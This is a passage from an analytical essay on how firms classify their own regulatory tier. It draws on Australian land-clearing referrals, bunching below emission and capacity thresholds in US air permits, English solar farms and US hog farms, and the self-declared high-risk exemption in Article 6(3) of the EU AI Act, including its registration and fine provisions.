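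A referral is closer to asking whether a project needs approval than to declaring that it does, so this is weaker evidence of over-classification than it seems. Some landholders refer work to get legal certainty. The National EPA mentions those who are about to sell a property or hand it on, and those who fear that someone will report the work. Still, the figures suggest that the developers who use the system tend towards caution, as British developers do.

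Fear of refusal gives developers little reason to avoid referral. Of the 1,846 controlled actions, the minister had approved 1,050 and refused 11, and the others were still undecided or had been abandoned. Adding the ten proposals rejected as clearly unacceptable gives 21 rejections, against 5,088 actions that could go ahead. By not referring, a developer mainly avoids the wait, the ecological surveys and any conditions of approval.

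Detection was unlikely, and the department had good reason to know where the gaps were. ANAO had noted in earlier audits that the department was unlikely to receive referrals for all the actions that needed them. In 2017 the department's own compliance office listed high volumes of agricultural clearing without referral or approval among the main risks. Officials considered responses the following year, but ANAO found no record of any work on them. In a second internal assessment, in 2019, the department observed that agricultural developers rarely made referrals despite the sector's large impact on the environment.

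ANAO's findings on compliance intelligence, the information a regulator uses to detect rule-breaking, are mostly about record-keeping. The department kept reports of suspected breaches in spreadsheets, case files in another system and referrals in a third, so no single place held all the information on a case. Staff overwrote tracking sheets when updating them, which erased earlier data and made trends hard to see. The department had started several projects to fix its systems since 2015 but had completed none by January 2020. It also lacked formal arrangements for regular data sharing with most state regulators, even though the states run their own controls on clearing.

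The department held maps of protected species and the locations of referred projects, and the government had satellite-derived maps of forest loss. University researchers combined such data and found millions of hectares where clearing may have gone undeclared, so most of the information an auditor would need to find undeclared cases already existed. The department could have used the maps to decide where to send inspectors. It would have needed more evidence to prosecute anyone, because a satellite image doesn't establish who cleared the land, whether the species was present or whether an exemption applied.

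Penalties were rare. In 2015 the electricity company Powercor and its contractor Vemco were liable for fines of A$200,000 for failing to refer the clearing of half a hectare of a critically endangered ecosystem. The researchers pointed out in The Conversation that landholders had cleared far larger areas without a referral and had faced no such enforcement.

### When officials choose the tier

One response is to require every developer to refer their projects and let officials classify them. Natalya Maitz, then a doctoral student at the University of Queensland, led a study of how well officials classified the projects referred to them. The study's dataset, *Referral impacts under EPBC Act* by Ward, Possingham and Maitz (2022), overlays the outlines of referred projects on species maps and records of woody vegetation loss in Queensland and New South Wales from 2000 to 2015.

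Projects that the government had judged unlikely to have a significant impact cleared 8,176 hectares of threatened-species habitat, according to the Biodiversity Council's *New study finds EPBC Act assessment decisions are having little effect* (2024). That was about half of the threatened-species habitat that the researchers found had been lost to referred projects. The University of Queensland (2023) reported no statistically significant difference between the amounts cleared by these projects and by those judged likely to have a significant impact. The lower-tier projects accounted for a larger share of the losses for some species, including 82% of the tiger quoll habitat and 72% of the grey-headed flying fox habitat lost to referred projects.

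Maitz went too far in calling the classification system "more or less worthless". Hectares are a crude measure of impact, because ten hectares where a species breeds can matter more than a hundred where it occasionally feeds, and officials are supposed to take this into account. Nationally, officials had also put more than twice as many referrals in the lower tier as in the upper one by 2019. If the ratio was similar in these two states, equal totals would mean that the average lower-tier project cleared less than half as much habitat as the average upper-tier one, which is roughly what a working system would produce.

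The quoll figure is harder to dismiss. As in Trentino, projects that officials let through one at a time added up to a large loss. Taylor, who also worked on this study, blames the lack of a consistent, quantitative basis for the decisions, such as a set number of hectares for a particular species.

Official screening can therefore fail too, and an AI law that took classification away from developers would still need a way to check the officials. But the two problems were quite different in scale. If 99% of the unreferred clearing in the 2019 study was lawful, the remaining 1% would still cover about 70,000 hectares, more than eight times the 8,176 hectares that officials let through. The comparison is rough, since the studies cover different regions and years, and some of the 8,176 hectares were probably in the right tier. Official decisions are also easier to check. Maitz and colleagues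 could test them because every referral has a location and an outcome on file. Outsiders can't do the same with a self-assessment that a landholder keeps privately or never wrote down.

### The 2025 reforms

The Australian parliament amended the Act in November 2025. The change that matters most for self-assessment concerns the exemption for continued land use. To qualify, a landholder must be continuing a lawful use that was under way just before July 2000, without expanding or intensifying it. Judging this requires a detailed history of the farm, which the landholder knows much better than any official. The Environmental Defenders Office's *Update on EPBC Act reforms* (2026) reports significant concerns that rural landholders had misapplied the exemption and that the department had failed to police it.

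Since December 2025 the exemption has no longer covered the clearing of vegetation that has stood for 15 years or more, except in forestry operations. It also no longer covers any clearing within 50 metres of a watercourse, wetland or drainage line in the Great Barrier Reef's catchment. Both limits depend largely on facts that can be checked from above. The National EPA directs farmers to free satellite archives to find out when their land was last cleared, and its investigators can use the same images. Lawmakers have in effect replaced part of a test that relied on the landholder's account with one that an outsider can check. AI rules could do the same, at least where a system's tier can depend on something observable, such as who its customers are.

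EDO points out that, even without the exemption, clearing old regrowth or land beside a stream needs no referral if it is unlikely to have a significant impact. The landholder still makes that judgement.

Self-assessment has therefore survived the reform, and the National EPA is explicit about this. Landholders do not submit their assessments. They keep them, for at least five years in uncertain or high-risk cases, and the agency may ask for a copy if it suspects that they reached the wrong conclusion. Its staff offer free meetings before a referral, but they will not rule on whether the landholder has to refer. To help with the decision, the agency sorts common farm work into three groups:

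- Low risk, such as grazing within the current footprint or maintaining firebreaks. Basic evidence like diary notes is enough.
- Medium risk, such as clearing small areas close to known habitat. The landholder should write a self-assessment and may want a meeting.
- High risk, such as clearing potential habitat that nobody has cleared before. The agency recommends a referral.

This guidance is useful, but the top group comes with only a recommendation, and a landholder who wrongly puts a job in the bottom group has little paperwork for anyone to check.

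Other changes strengthen enforcement. The National EPA's *Next tranche of environment protection reforms and National Environmental Standards* (2026) describes higher penalties for the most serious breaches and wider audit powers. In urgent cases, the agency can also issue environment protection orders that stop work for up to 14 days, and it can extend them once for the same period. When it investigates, it considers intent, past conduct and the quality of the landholder's records. A farmer who made reasonable enquiries and wrote down the reasoning can expect more lenient treatment than one who made no enquiries. This is a sensible way to separate honest error from evasion, although someone determined to evade the rules can also produce good records.

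Farm groups say that the rules will catch honest people. Shane McCarthy, president of the Queensland group AgForce, told Beef Central that the rules were "a trap", because farmers face civil or criminal penalties for a wrong self-assessment and cannot legally rely on the official guidance. The National EPA does disclaim liability for anyone who relies on its guide. *Farmers call for EPBC enforcement pause* (Crosby, 2026) reports complaints from farmers in New South Wales that they had followed state rules and obtained approval, only to learn years later that they had broken federal law. This is a plausible source of honest under-classification, since a farmer with a state permit may well assume that no other approval is needed. It would also be fairly cheap to reduce, for instance by having the state office that issues the permit ask about federal approval.

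### Early enforcement

There are signs that the new agency is looking for undeclared clearing. *Murray Watt’s EPBC announcement raises more questions than answers* (Barker, 2026) reports that the agency issued its first environment protection order in October 2026, to Wombinoo Station in North Queensland. The order halted clearing on 1,600 hectares, including the burning of trees that were already down. The agency estimated that further work could send more than 1,000 tonnes of fine sediment a year towards the Great Barrier Reef. The order was temporary and the investigation was still open, so the order does not establish that the owners broke the law. Matt Canavan, a senator who leads the rural-based Nationals and opposes the changes, said there were more than 100 open investigations into the clearing of regrowth.

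An allegation from the first weeks of the new rules shows why the narrower exemption may be easier to enforce. The Australian Conservation Foundation's *Deforestation Evidence Case Studies* documents the bulldozing of 43 hectares on a Queensland cattle property between 7 and 19 December 2025, without a referral. Most of the vegetation was 17 to 22 years old, and part of the property is mapped as containing an endangered type of woodland. If those ages are right, the owner could not have relied on the continued-use exemption for most of the clearing. The owner could still dispute whether the impact was likely to be significant.

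Investigations and a stop-work order show that the regulator is active, but not whether landholders now classify their own clearing more accurately. A rise in farm referrals would not show that either, since some of the extra referrals might be unnecessary. A better measure would be to repeat the satellite comparison for clearing since December 2025, counting only vegetation older than 15 years and land close to the Reef's waterways. This would leave out clearing covered by the continued-use exemption, and a sample of site visits could then establish how much of the unreferred clearing had a significant impact.

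## Facilities and projects sized just below a legal threshold

Australian law does not set a threshold in hectares for landholders to stay below. A numerical threshold makes avoidance easier to plan, but also easier to detect. If enough developers keep their projects just under the threshold, a chart of project sizes will have a bump there. Economists can measure this bunching with little more than a list of sizes, even if no one inspects the projects.

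### Measuring bunching

Suppose a law puts heavier duties on any factory that could emit 100 tons or more of a pollutant a year. A researcher sorts the factories into ten-ton bands and counts how many fall in each. The researcher then estimates what the counts would have been without the rule by fitting a smooth curve to the bands away from 100 tons and extending it across the bands near 100 tons, where the rule may have changed behaviour. Subtracting the curve from the real counts gives the excess below the threshold and the shortfall above it.

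| Potential emissions (tons a year) | Expected from the curve | Observed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 90 | 120 | 120 | 0 |
| 90 to 100 | 110 | 170 | +60 |
| 100 to 110 | 100 | 65 | −35 |
| 110 to 120 | 90 | 75 | −15 |
| 120 to 130 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

There are 60 more factories than expected just below the threshold and 50 fewer just above it. The simplest explanation is that 50 of the 190 factories that would have been just above the threshold, or 26%, were built just below it instead. The other ten extra factories may exist only because the lighter tier made them worth building.

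New projects can account for nearly all of the excess. Srivastav (2022), in *Bringing Early-Stage Technologies to Market*, studied a British subsidy that guaranteed a price for electricity from solar farms of up to 5 megawatts (MW). Far more farms opened at that limit than the curve predicted. Farms that would not otherwise have been built made up 94% of the response, and the other 6% came from developers who would otherwise have built bigger ones. The bunching disappeared when the government cut the subsidy heavily in 2016, which is good evidence that the subsidy caused it.

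A bunching chart also can't show how the extra factories got below the threshold. One owner may have installed smaller boilers, another may have accepted a legal cap on operating hours, and a third may have put a false figure on the application. All three add to the same bump, so researchers need other evidence to tell them apart.

### Air-pollution permits in the United States

Under the US Clean Air Act, a plant is a "major source" if it has the potential to emit at least 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year. The threshold is lower where the air is worst, at 25 tons in areas with extreme pollution and 10 tons for some pollutants in California's South Coast district. Major sources face tighter emission standards and more frequent permit renewals, and in polluted areas they may have to pay for emission reductions elsewhere.

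Potential to emit is the most a plant could release, given its design, pollution controls and any binding permit limits. It can be far more than the plant actually releases. Consultants usually prepare the estimate, unit by unit, so here too the developer's side does most of the measuring.

In *Size-Based Environmental Regulation*, Ozaltun, Shapiro and Walker (2025) collected these estimates for 46,348 facilities in nine states, mostly from the 1990s to the 2010s. Many facilities appear in several years, which gives 426,968 observations, about half of them from Illinois. For each facility, they used the pollutant with the highest potential emissions relative to its limit. They found substantial bunching just below the limit and concluded that many large firms shrink to avoid the major-source rules.

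In their model, a firm above the 100-ton threshold pays a fixed cost and a higher effective price for each ton it emits. A firm that would otherwise be slightly over the threshold does better by shrinking to just under it, but a much larger firm would lose too much output by doing so. Being a major source is worthwhile only for plants with the potential to emit about 124 tons or more, so in theory no plants should fall between 100 and 124. The model also allows for firms missing their planned figure by about 8%, so it predicts fewer plants in that range rather than none.

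Facilities below the threshold also face fewer checks. The researchers combined inspections, certifications, penalties and other actions into one index, which was about half a standard deviation higher for major sources. Part of that difference is automatic, because major sources have more paperwork to certify. Even so, a plant wrongly placed in the lower tier is less likely to be visited by an inspector who would notice the error. In the inequality *S* > *p* × *F*, a low declaration saves *S* and may also reduce *p*.

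Ozaltun and colleagues describe potential to emit as hard, but not impossible, to manipulate. To test for manipulation, they compare it with actual emissions from state inventories for plants within 20 tons of the threshold. If owners just below the threshold had understated their plants' potential, actual emissions should be unusually high relative to the declared figure. If they had really shrunk their plants, actual emissions should be lower too. The researchers plotted both comparisons in a September 2025 presentation but drew no conclusion about manipulation, so it remains unclear how much of the bunching is false reporting.

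Even a clear jump in the ratio of actual to potential emissions would be hard to interpret. Plants near the threshold emit only about a fifth of their potential on average, which leaves room to lower their potential without cutting emissions. Imagine a factory that could emit 150 tons by running around the clock but runs eight hours a day and emits 50. If its owner accepts a limit of 15 hours a day, its potential falls to about 94 tons while its emissions stay at 50. The ratio rises from 33% to 53%, much as it would if the owner had lied about the factory's potential.

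Permit records can help show whether a reduction is real. When ExxonMobil amended a permit for its Baton Rouge chemical works in 2019, it removed emission sources belonging to rubber production that it had permanently shut down. An inspector can confirm that kind of reduction by looking at the equipment. A lower emissions figure with no change to the equipment, hours or controls would deserve more suspicion.

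### Permit limits that nobody can verify

Regulators use the term "synthetic minor" for a plant that accepts binding limits to stay under the threshold. The United States had 27,498 synthetic minor sources in 2019, more than twice its 12,282 major sources, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *EPA Should Conduct More Oversight of Synthetic-Minor-Source Permitting* (2021). The practice is lawful and can serve the rule's purpose, since the factory in the example can no longer run around the clock, but inspectors must be able to check the limit.

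The auditors reviewed 30 permits for 16 natural gas facilities in Colorado and Oklahoma, all with potential emissions of at least 80% of the major-source threshold. They had picked an industry and two states with many such plants, so the results don't represent the whole country. Twenty-three of the permits did not fully meet the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) guidance on enforceable limits. Of the 523 individual limits, 96 lacked enough documentation to verify them, and 55 lacked the monitoring needed to tell whether pollution controls worked as well as the permit assumed. For 26 limits in Oklahoma, the permits did not specify how to determine compliance, so an operator whose usual calculation gave too high a figure could switch to a more favourable one.

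One facility would have emitted 1,127 tons of volatile organic compounds a year without controls. Its permit assumed that a device for burning off the fumes would destroy 95% of them, leaving 56 tons. At 91%, the facility would emit about 101 tons, which would put it in the major-source tier. At 60%, the rate EPA researchers measured at one of eight sites in a 2014 study, it would emit 451 tons. Most permits for such devices required operators to check that the pilot light was on and to look for smoke, neither of which measures the percentage destroyed. Colorado officials told the auditors that companies' own field tests showed the devices reaching 95% most of the time.

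The margin below the threshold can also be very small. The auditors calculated that at another facility, with permitted emissions of about 95 tons, the annual total would rise to just over 100 tons if a single device ran at 60% for six days.

The states had inspected all 16 facilities on schedule, but the inspectors were checking whether operators complied with their permits. A plant can comply with a badly written permit and still emit enough to be a major source.

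An operator who trusts the manufacturer's 95% can exceed the threshold without knowing it, so none of this establishes fraud. Something similar probably happened in the wood-pellet industry. The Environmental Integrity Project, a nonprofit whose 2018 research the auditors summarise, examined 21 pellet plants and found that seven had exceeded their permit limits. Most pellet plants had only a blanket promise to emit less than 249 tons, just under the 250-ton line in the relevant programme. The industry was new, and its engineers had relied on unproven figures for how much each process emits. After further testing, Louisiana required two plants to get major-source permits. The owners may not have known their real emissions, even though their plants' figures would have looked like deliberate avoidance on a bunching chart.

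It makes sense to inspect plants just below the threshold more often, and EPA policy is to visit those at 80% or more of it at least every five years. A second audit by the EPA Office of Inspector General, *The EPA Did Not Ensure that Two of the Largest Air Oversight Agencies* (2024), found that neither Texas nor the South Coast district in California had identified these plants. The auditors found 18 in Texas and 109 in the South Coast district that seemed to qualify. Regulators had not visited 11 of the Texas plants or 27 of the South Coast plants in six years. Texas replied that no law required it to track them, and the South Coast district disputed that its plants qualified.

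### British solar farms and the 50 MW line

In England, the Planning Act 2008 required national government approval for solar farms above 50 MW and left smaller ones to local councils. By December 2024, developers had built or were planning 174 solar farms at 49.9 MW and had proposed none between 50 and 99.9 MW, according to the trade association Solar Energy UK's *Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (2024).

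The national route was slow and expensive. *6 months on* (Frankham X Alpaca Communications, 2026), by a planning consultancy and a communications firm, estimates that it took three to four and a half years, compared with 12 to 18 months when a council approved the application the first time. It also estimates that national consent for a farm just over 50 MW typically cost £750,000 to £2 million, compared with a council application fee of about £183,000. That comparison exaggerates the difference, because the fee is only part of the cost of a local application.

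Developers who did go through the national process had a reason to build much bigger projects to justify the extra cost. Solar Power Portal (2025) describes the result as a "planning dead zone" between 50 and 150 MW. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner noted in *Proposed planning policy for wind and solar farms* (2025) that many projects in the national system were at 150 MW.

Developers probably did build most of these projects smaller, rather than understate their size. A developer whose grid operator offered a 75 MW connection would often build 50 MW and leave the rest unused, according to Frankham X Alpaca Communications. If it had built all 75 MW, it would have had difficulty hiding the extra 25 MW from the company that receives the electricity. The energy minister, Lord Hunt, told the House of Lords that projects were "artificially capping their capacity" (Hansard, 2025). Another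 peer, Lord Teverson, said the owners of every solar farm he had visited in recent years gave its size as 49.5 MW. The owners had little reason to hide this, since staying under the threshold was legal.

Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters turn into alternating current for the grid. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, it was unclear whether the threshold applied to the capacity of the panels or the inverters until the government settled on the inverters. Before then, a farm with 60 MW of panels and 49.9 MW of inverters could accurately be described as above or below the threshold, depending on which capacity was used.

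Megawatts are also a rough guide to a farm's effect on its surroundings. Government planning policy assumes that each megawatt takes 1.6 to 2.25 hectares, so a 49.9 MW farm could cover 80 to 112 hectares. A compact 60 MW farm would cover 96, so the farm in the lower tier may take up more land.

On 31 December 2025 the government raised the threshold to 100 MW, having first proposed 150 MW. Frankham X Alpaca Communications list seven early projects that can use the local route as a result. Two are at 55 and 60 MW, and the other five are between 98 and 100 MW. Seven projects prove very little, but the bunching may be moving to the new threshold, which the government had planned in its impact assessment to watch for. Whether that would be bad depends on how large the projects would otherwise have been, which their current size doesn't show. Ministers wanted farms that would have been 49.9 MW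 under the old rule to grow to 99.9 MW, but a 99.9 MW farm that would otherwise have been 140 MW is a new case of avoidance.

### Hog farms near 2,500 head

American hog farms allow a better comparison because the rules became stricter while the size threshold stayed the same. In 2003 the EPA tightened its water-pollution rules for farms with at least 2,500 full-sized hogs, requiring them to get permits and limit how much manure they spread on their land. *Effects of Size-Based Environmental Regulations* (Sneeringer and Key, 2011) used the national farm census to compare farm sizes before and after the change.

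The economists' summary, *Stricter Rules Prompt Livestock Producers To Choose Farm Size Just Below Regulatory Cutoff* (2012), reports that the distribution of farm sizes was smooth across the 2,500-hog line in 2002 but had a sharp break there by 2007. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Going Half Hog* (2012), they estimated that 7.7% of the farms that would otherwise have had 2,500 to 5,000 hogs stayed below the line. Among new farms the share was 10.5%. In some states it was as high as 23%. New farms accounted for most of the avoidance, which makes sense because planning a smaller barn is cheaper than leaving part of an existing one empty.

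Standard barn sizes, rather than avoidance of the rules, can explain some of the bump. The industry's standard barn holds 1,200 hogs, so a farm with two barns has 2,400, just under the limit. In an early draft, *Effects of Clean Water Act Regulations on Firm-Level Decisions in Agriculture* (2010), Sneeringer and Key checked this by examining farms with one barn or three. Those sizes were also more common than the smooth curve predicted, but the excess at 2,400 grew much more after the new rules. Adjusting for the standard barn lowered the estimated avoidance but did not eliminate it.

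False reporting is a less likely explanation here than in air permits, because the farmers gave these numbers to a statistical census, not to the environmental regulator, and so had less reason to understate them. However, a farmer who had told the regulator 2,400 might repeat the figure for consistency. Nobody in the study counted hogs, so we can say only that most of the farms were probably as small as their owners reported. The draft treats this kind of avoidance as a form of compliance.

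### When real downsizing defeats the rule

Complying with a size limit doesn't necessarily reduce pollution. If a rule cuts pollution per hog by 30% on farms above the limit, a single farm with 4,800 hogs pollutes as much as 3,360 hogs did before. If two neighbours with 2,400 hogs each supply the market instead, and both are below the limit, pollution doesn't fall, even though everyone has reported truthfully and followed the law. As with Ireland's forests, a ban on project splitting wouldn't help if the farms belonged to unrelated people.

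Something like this seems to have happened in Iowa, which raises about a third of American hogs. *Size-based regulation and water quality* (Chen, Lade and colleagues, 2025) matched the state's farm records to downstream water monitors. After the 2003 rules, ammonia fell by 6 to 8 percentage points downstream of large farms, but phosphorus and dissolved oxygen improved little or not at all. Pollution rose downstream of mid-sized farms, which were exempt. Because the number of mid-sized farms had grown relative to large ones, the researchers estimated that the rules had little discernible effect on overall water quality.

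In Ohio State University's *Study Uncovers the Impact of Clean Water Act Regulations on Water Quality* (2025), Chen attributes the growth in mid-sized farms to the rules, which encouraged smaller farms to enter the industry and stay under the limit. Some of that growth could have other causes. The water monitors provide evidence that doesn't depend on what farmers declare, but they can't always show why the water is dirtier. Dirtier water downstream of an exempt farm could also mean that the farm has more hogs than its records show.

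Solar developers who kept their projects below the threshold did less harm than hog farmers who did the same. Councils still examined each 49.9 MW project, so the main loss was electricity that developers could have generated. The hog farms just under the limit avoided the new federal duties, and their manure still reached the rivers. Regulators could reduce the incentive to stay small by making duties rise gradually with size, so that farmers would have no particular number to stay below. But regulators would then have to deal with thousands of small farms, which a threshold is meant to spare them.

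## The exemption from high-risk status in the EU AI Act

Most systems under the EU's AI Act have no numerical threshold like those for solar developers and hog farmers, because their tier depends on their intended purpose, which the provider describes. Article 6(3) also lets a provider accept that its software has a use on the Act's high-risk list and still declare that the software is not high-risk.

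### Two routes to the high-risk tier

The Act has four tiers. The first is banned practices. The European Commission counts nine of these, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work. The ninth ban, on apps that make fake nude images of real people, applies from 2 December 2026. The second tier is high-risk systems, the third is systems that only have to meet disclosure rules, and the fourth is everything else. General-purpose models have their own rules, which depend partly on training compute.

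A system is high-risk because of product safety law if it is itself a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside check of that product. The European Commission's draft guidelines give the example of software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance to save fuel. Saving fuel is not a safety function, but the software is still a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a build-up of carbon monoxide. Software that only schedules the heating is not a safety component, because the worst result of a failure is a cold house or a higher bill.

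The Commission notes that providers have a lot of control over the first of these tests, which is based on what the system is for, and less over the second, which is based on what happens when it fails. Lawmakers kept both tests when they amended the Act in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), software used solely for purposes such as convenience or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

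The other route to high-risk status is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Within each area, only the listed uses count, such as scoring exams, assessing a person's creditworthiness and filtering job applications. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may currently need an outside body to check their compliance. A company that sells hiring software decides whether the heavy duties apply and, if they do, whether it has met them.

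The exemption in Article 6(3) is available only for systems on the Annex III list, and it doesn't apply yet. The July amendment moved the start date for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for the product route to 2 August 2028, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. By October 2026, only one of the standards had appeared, according to the European Parliament's research service.

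The late start also lets companies lawfully delay or avoid the high-risk duties by launching early. A system already on the market before the relevant date does not have to meet them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to the amendment, one unit is enough. If a company lawfully sells a single copy of its hiring software in November 2027, it can go on selling the same version without meeting the duties. The company will also be the first to judge whether each later update is "significant".

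### The four conditions, applied to a CV-ranking tool

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system with a listed use is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. This applies if the system does any one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
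- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment relevant to a listed use.

The Commission's draft treats this list as complete. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), a lawyers' commentary, notes that the draft appears to rule out any general exemption for systems that pose little risk. If that reading holds, a provider can't avoid high-risk status by calculating a tiny probability of harm, a tactic Gasiola and colleagues call risk hacking, and must show that the system performs one of the four kinds of task. Disputes would then be about the meaning of words like "narrow" and "preparatory".

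Suppose a company sells software that compares each applicant's CV with a job description, scores the applicant and shows the recruiter a ranked list. The recruiter can open any CV and makes the final choice, so the company calls the software "preparatory".

The European Commission's examples of a **narrow procedural task** include converting scanned documents to text, detecting duplicates and sorting school applications by the grade applied for. Scoring and ranking do not qualify because they involve a value judgement. Even labelling documents "useful" and "less useful" goes too far, so the CV tool does not meet this condition.

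**Improving completed human work.** This condition requires that a person has finished an activity and produced a result, which the system then refines without materially changing it. Software that flags contradictions in a finished report could qualify. In the CV example, nobody has assessed the applicants yet, so there is nothing to improve. If the company had recruiters make a quick first list and the software then reordered it, the reordering would change applicants' chances, and the Commission's draft excludes improvements that alter anyone's legal or economic position.

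**Detecting patterns in decisions.** An exempt system may compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out discrepancies for a person to review. For example, a school could use one to find inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. An exempt system may not infer criteria from past decisions and use them to propose a new assessment. A CV tool that learns from a company's past hires does this before anyone has made a decision that it could check.

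The company relies on the **preparatory task** condition. The Commission reads "preparatory" to mean work that comes before the assessment and has very little effect on it, such as indexing or searching. This is narrower than the ordinary English meaning, which would cover drawing up a ranked list for a recruiter. A system that gives an official the relevant legal provisions can qualify, but one that recommends a decision or evaluates the particular case can't. Under the draft, hiring software may be doing preparatory work when it converts file formats or sorts degrees into standard categories, but not when it produces suitability scores.

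The CV tool therefore fails all four conditions. It would be high-risk even if it met one, because the Act never exempts a system that profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their likely performance at work, and scoring applicants fits that definition closely.

The rule on profiling can also keep systems that seem harmless in the high-risk category. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to detect departures from its normal hiring decisions, which could satisfy the third condition for exemption. But the software also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. That is profiling, so the system stays high-risk even though it doesn't rank applicants.

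The company could lawfully reach the lower tier by removing the scores and the ranking. A tool that only puts every CV into the same layout would probably qualify. The Commission makes a similar distinction for software that writes job descriptions. The system should be exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications and the software writes the text, but it is high-risk if the software chooses the qualifications, since those choices affect who can get the job.

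A harder case is a tool that extracts each applicant's years of experience into a table and lets the recruiter sort by that column. The software presents facts, which the Commission would generally allow, and the recruiter chooses what to sort by. But a busy recruiter may read only the first 20 rows, so if the table is already sorted by experience when it opens, the product is close to being a ranking tool. Two careful lawyers could disagree in good faith about whether that version qualifies for the exemption.

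### What the provider records and registers

A provider that claims the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service. Under the Commission's draft, the provider should explain the system's intended purpose, why the use is on the Annex III list, which condition applies and why, and why the system does not profile anyone. The provider keeps this document and hands it over if a national authority asks.

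The provider must also register the system in an EU database. In 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish this duty for exempted systems, but lawmakers kept it, calling it "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" in the amending regulation. But they shortened the form by deleting the brief summary of the grounds for the exemption and the list of member states where the system is available.

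The remaining fields cover the provider's identity and contact details, the system's name and intended purpose, the condition the provider relied on, and whether the system is still on the market. Systems for policing and border control go into a section that the public can't see. The entry for the CV tool might describe it as "software that helps recruiters organise applications" and cite the fourth condition, without revealing that the software ranks people.

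The register is still useful because it narrows an auditor's search. In the earlier example, an auditor had to search for 30 false declarations among 930 unlisted systems. Suppose 20 of those 30 had claimed the exemption and registered, along with 40 systems that did qualify. A random sample of 20 from these 60 entries would contain six or seven false declarations on average, compared with fewer than one in a random sample of 20 from the original 930.

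The other ten false declarations would still be hard to find. A provider has to claim the exemption and register only if it admits that its system has a listed use. If a company sells a "text-scoring tool" and denies that it is for hiring, the Act doesn't require it to register the tool or write an assessment under Article 6(4). An authority then has less evidence to examine than if the company had admitted the use and wrongly claimed the exemption.

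The register also no longer lists the countries where an exempted system is on sale, so a French authority that wants to check a sample of those sold in France cannot pick them out. Lawmakers justified the shorter form as a way to cut costs, but the saving must be small, since the provider still has to write down its full reasons.

Customers can help with enforcement. The Commission encourages deployers, the organisations that use AI systems, to look up a supplier's exemption before they buy. An employer that sees its CV-ranking software registered as "preparatory" has a good reason to ask questions, because it would have duties of its own if the software were high-risk. But the prospect of those duties might also discourage it from asking.

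### Reclassification and fines

Article 80 lets a market surveillance authority overrule the provider. If the authority has sufficient reason to think an exempted system is high-risk, it evaluates the system against the four conditions and the Commission's guidelines. If it concludes that the provider was wrong, it orders the provider to bring the system into compliance by a set deadline.

Article 6(4) requires providers to supply their documented assessment on request, so the authority can ask for it without suspecting a problem. It could therefore pick exempted systems at random from the register and read their assessments. It is unclear whether authorities will have the staff to do this.

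Under Article 80, a provider that misclassifies its system by mistake faces a fine only if it fails to correct the error by the deadline, while one that does so to avoid the high-risk requirements faces a fine straight away. This is fair to honest providers, but it also gives dishonest ones a reason to prepare documentation that makes a deliberate misclassification look like a mistake. If the authority can't prove intent, the provider may escape a fine by correcting the classification on time, having avoided the costs of compliance until then.

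Clear guidelines would weaken that defence. A company could plausibly have believed in 2025 that ranking CVs was "preparatory", but that will be much harder to believe once official guidelines use CV ranking as an example of a high-risk system.

A provider that breaches its high-risk duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two, and the July amendment extended this rule to "small mid-caps", the next size up. This difference has a large effect on the inequality *S* > *p* × *F*. The table uses the earlier example in which a false declaration saves €250,000.

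| Annual turnover | Maximum fine | Chance of detection needed to cancel the saving |
|---|---|---|
| €5 million | €150,000 | more than 100% |
| €10 million | €300,000 | 83% |
| €50 million | €1.5 million | 17% |
| €100 million | €3 million | 8% |

For the smallest company in the table, the fine would be lower than the saving even if the authority caught every offender. The calculation slightly overstates the incentive to avoid compliance, because a company that is caught must also comply from then on and may lose customers. A small company might also spend less than €250,000 on compliance, especially as the amendment simplifies some of the paperwork for smaller firms. But these are maximum fines, and a first offender would probably pay less. For start-ups, at least, the Act relies more on the order to comply than on the fine.

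Giving an authority misleading information in reply to a request is a separate offence, with a maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. As worded, the offence doesn't clearly cover a misleading entry that a provider puts in the register unprompted.

The amendment strengthens the powers of the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body. The office supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as an AI assistant made by the firm that trained its model. The amendment lets the office enter business premises, order access to a system and impose fines up to the €15 million or 3% maximum for any breach of the Act, which would include failing to register an exempted system. For systems under national supervision, the Act does not list failure to register among the breaches that carry that maximum, so the penalty depends on national law.

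### Stated purposes, disclaimers and systems in parts

The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A provider therefore cannot limit the intended purpose by describing it narrowly in only one of these places. If a company tells the regulator that its tool "organises documents" and tells customers that it "finds your best candidates", it has stated both purposes.

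The European Commission takes the same approach to products with many possible uses. If a provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose. A disclaimer has to be clear, concrete and consistent with the rest of the provider's materials.

A genuine disclaimer has legal value. A customer that turns a low-risk system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose becomes the provider and takes on all the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help by handing over documentation and giving technical access. Under the amended Act, it does not have to do so if it clearly specified that its system was not to be turned into a high-risk one. This exception is reasonable when a customer misuses a product, but it also means that a vendor can gain by excluding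 a use that it expects some of its customers to adopt.

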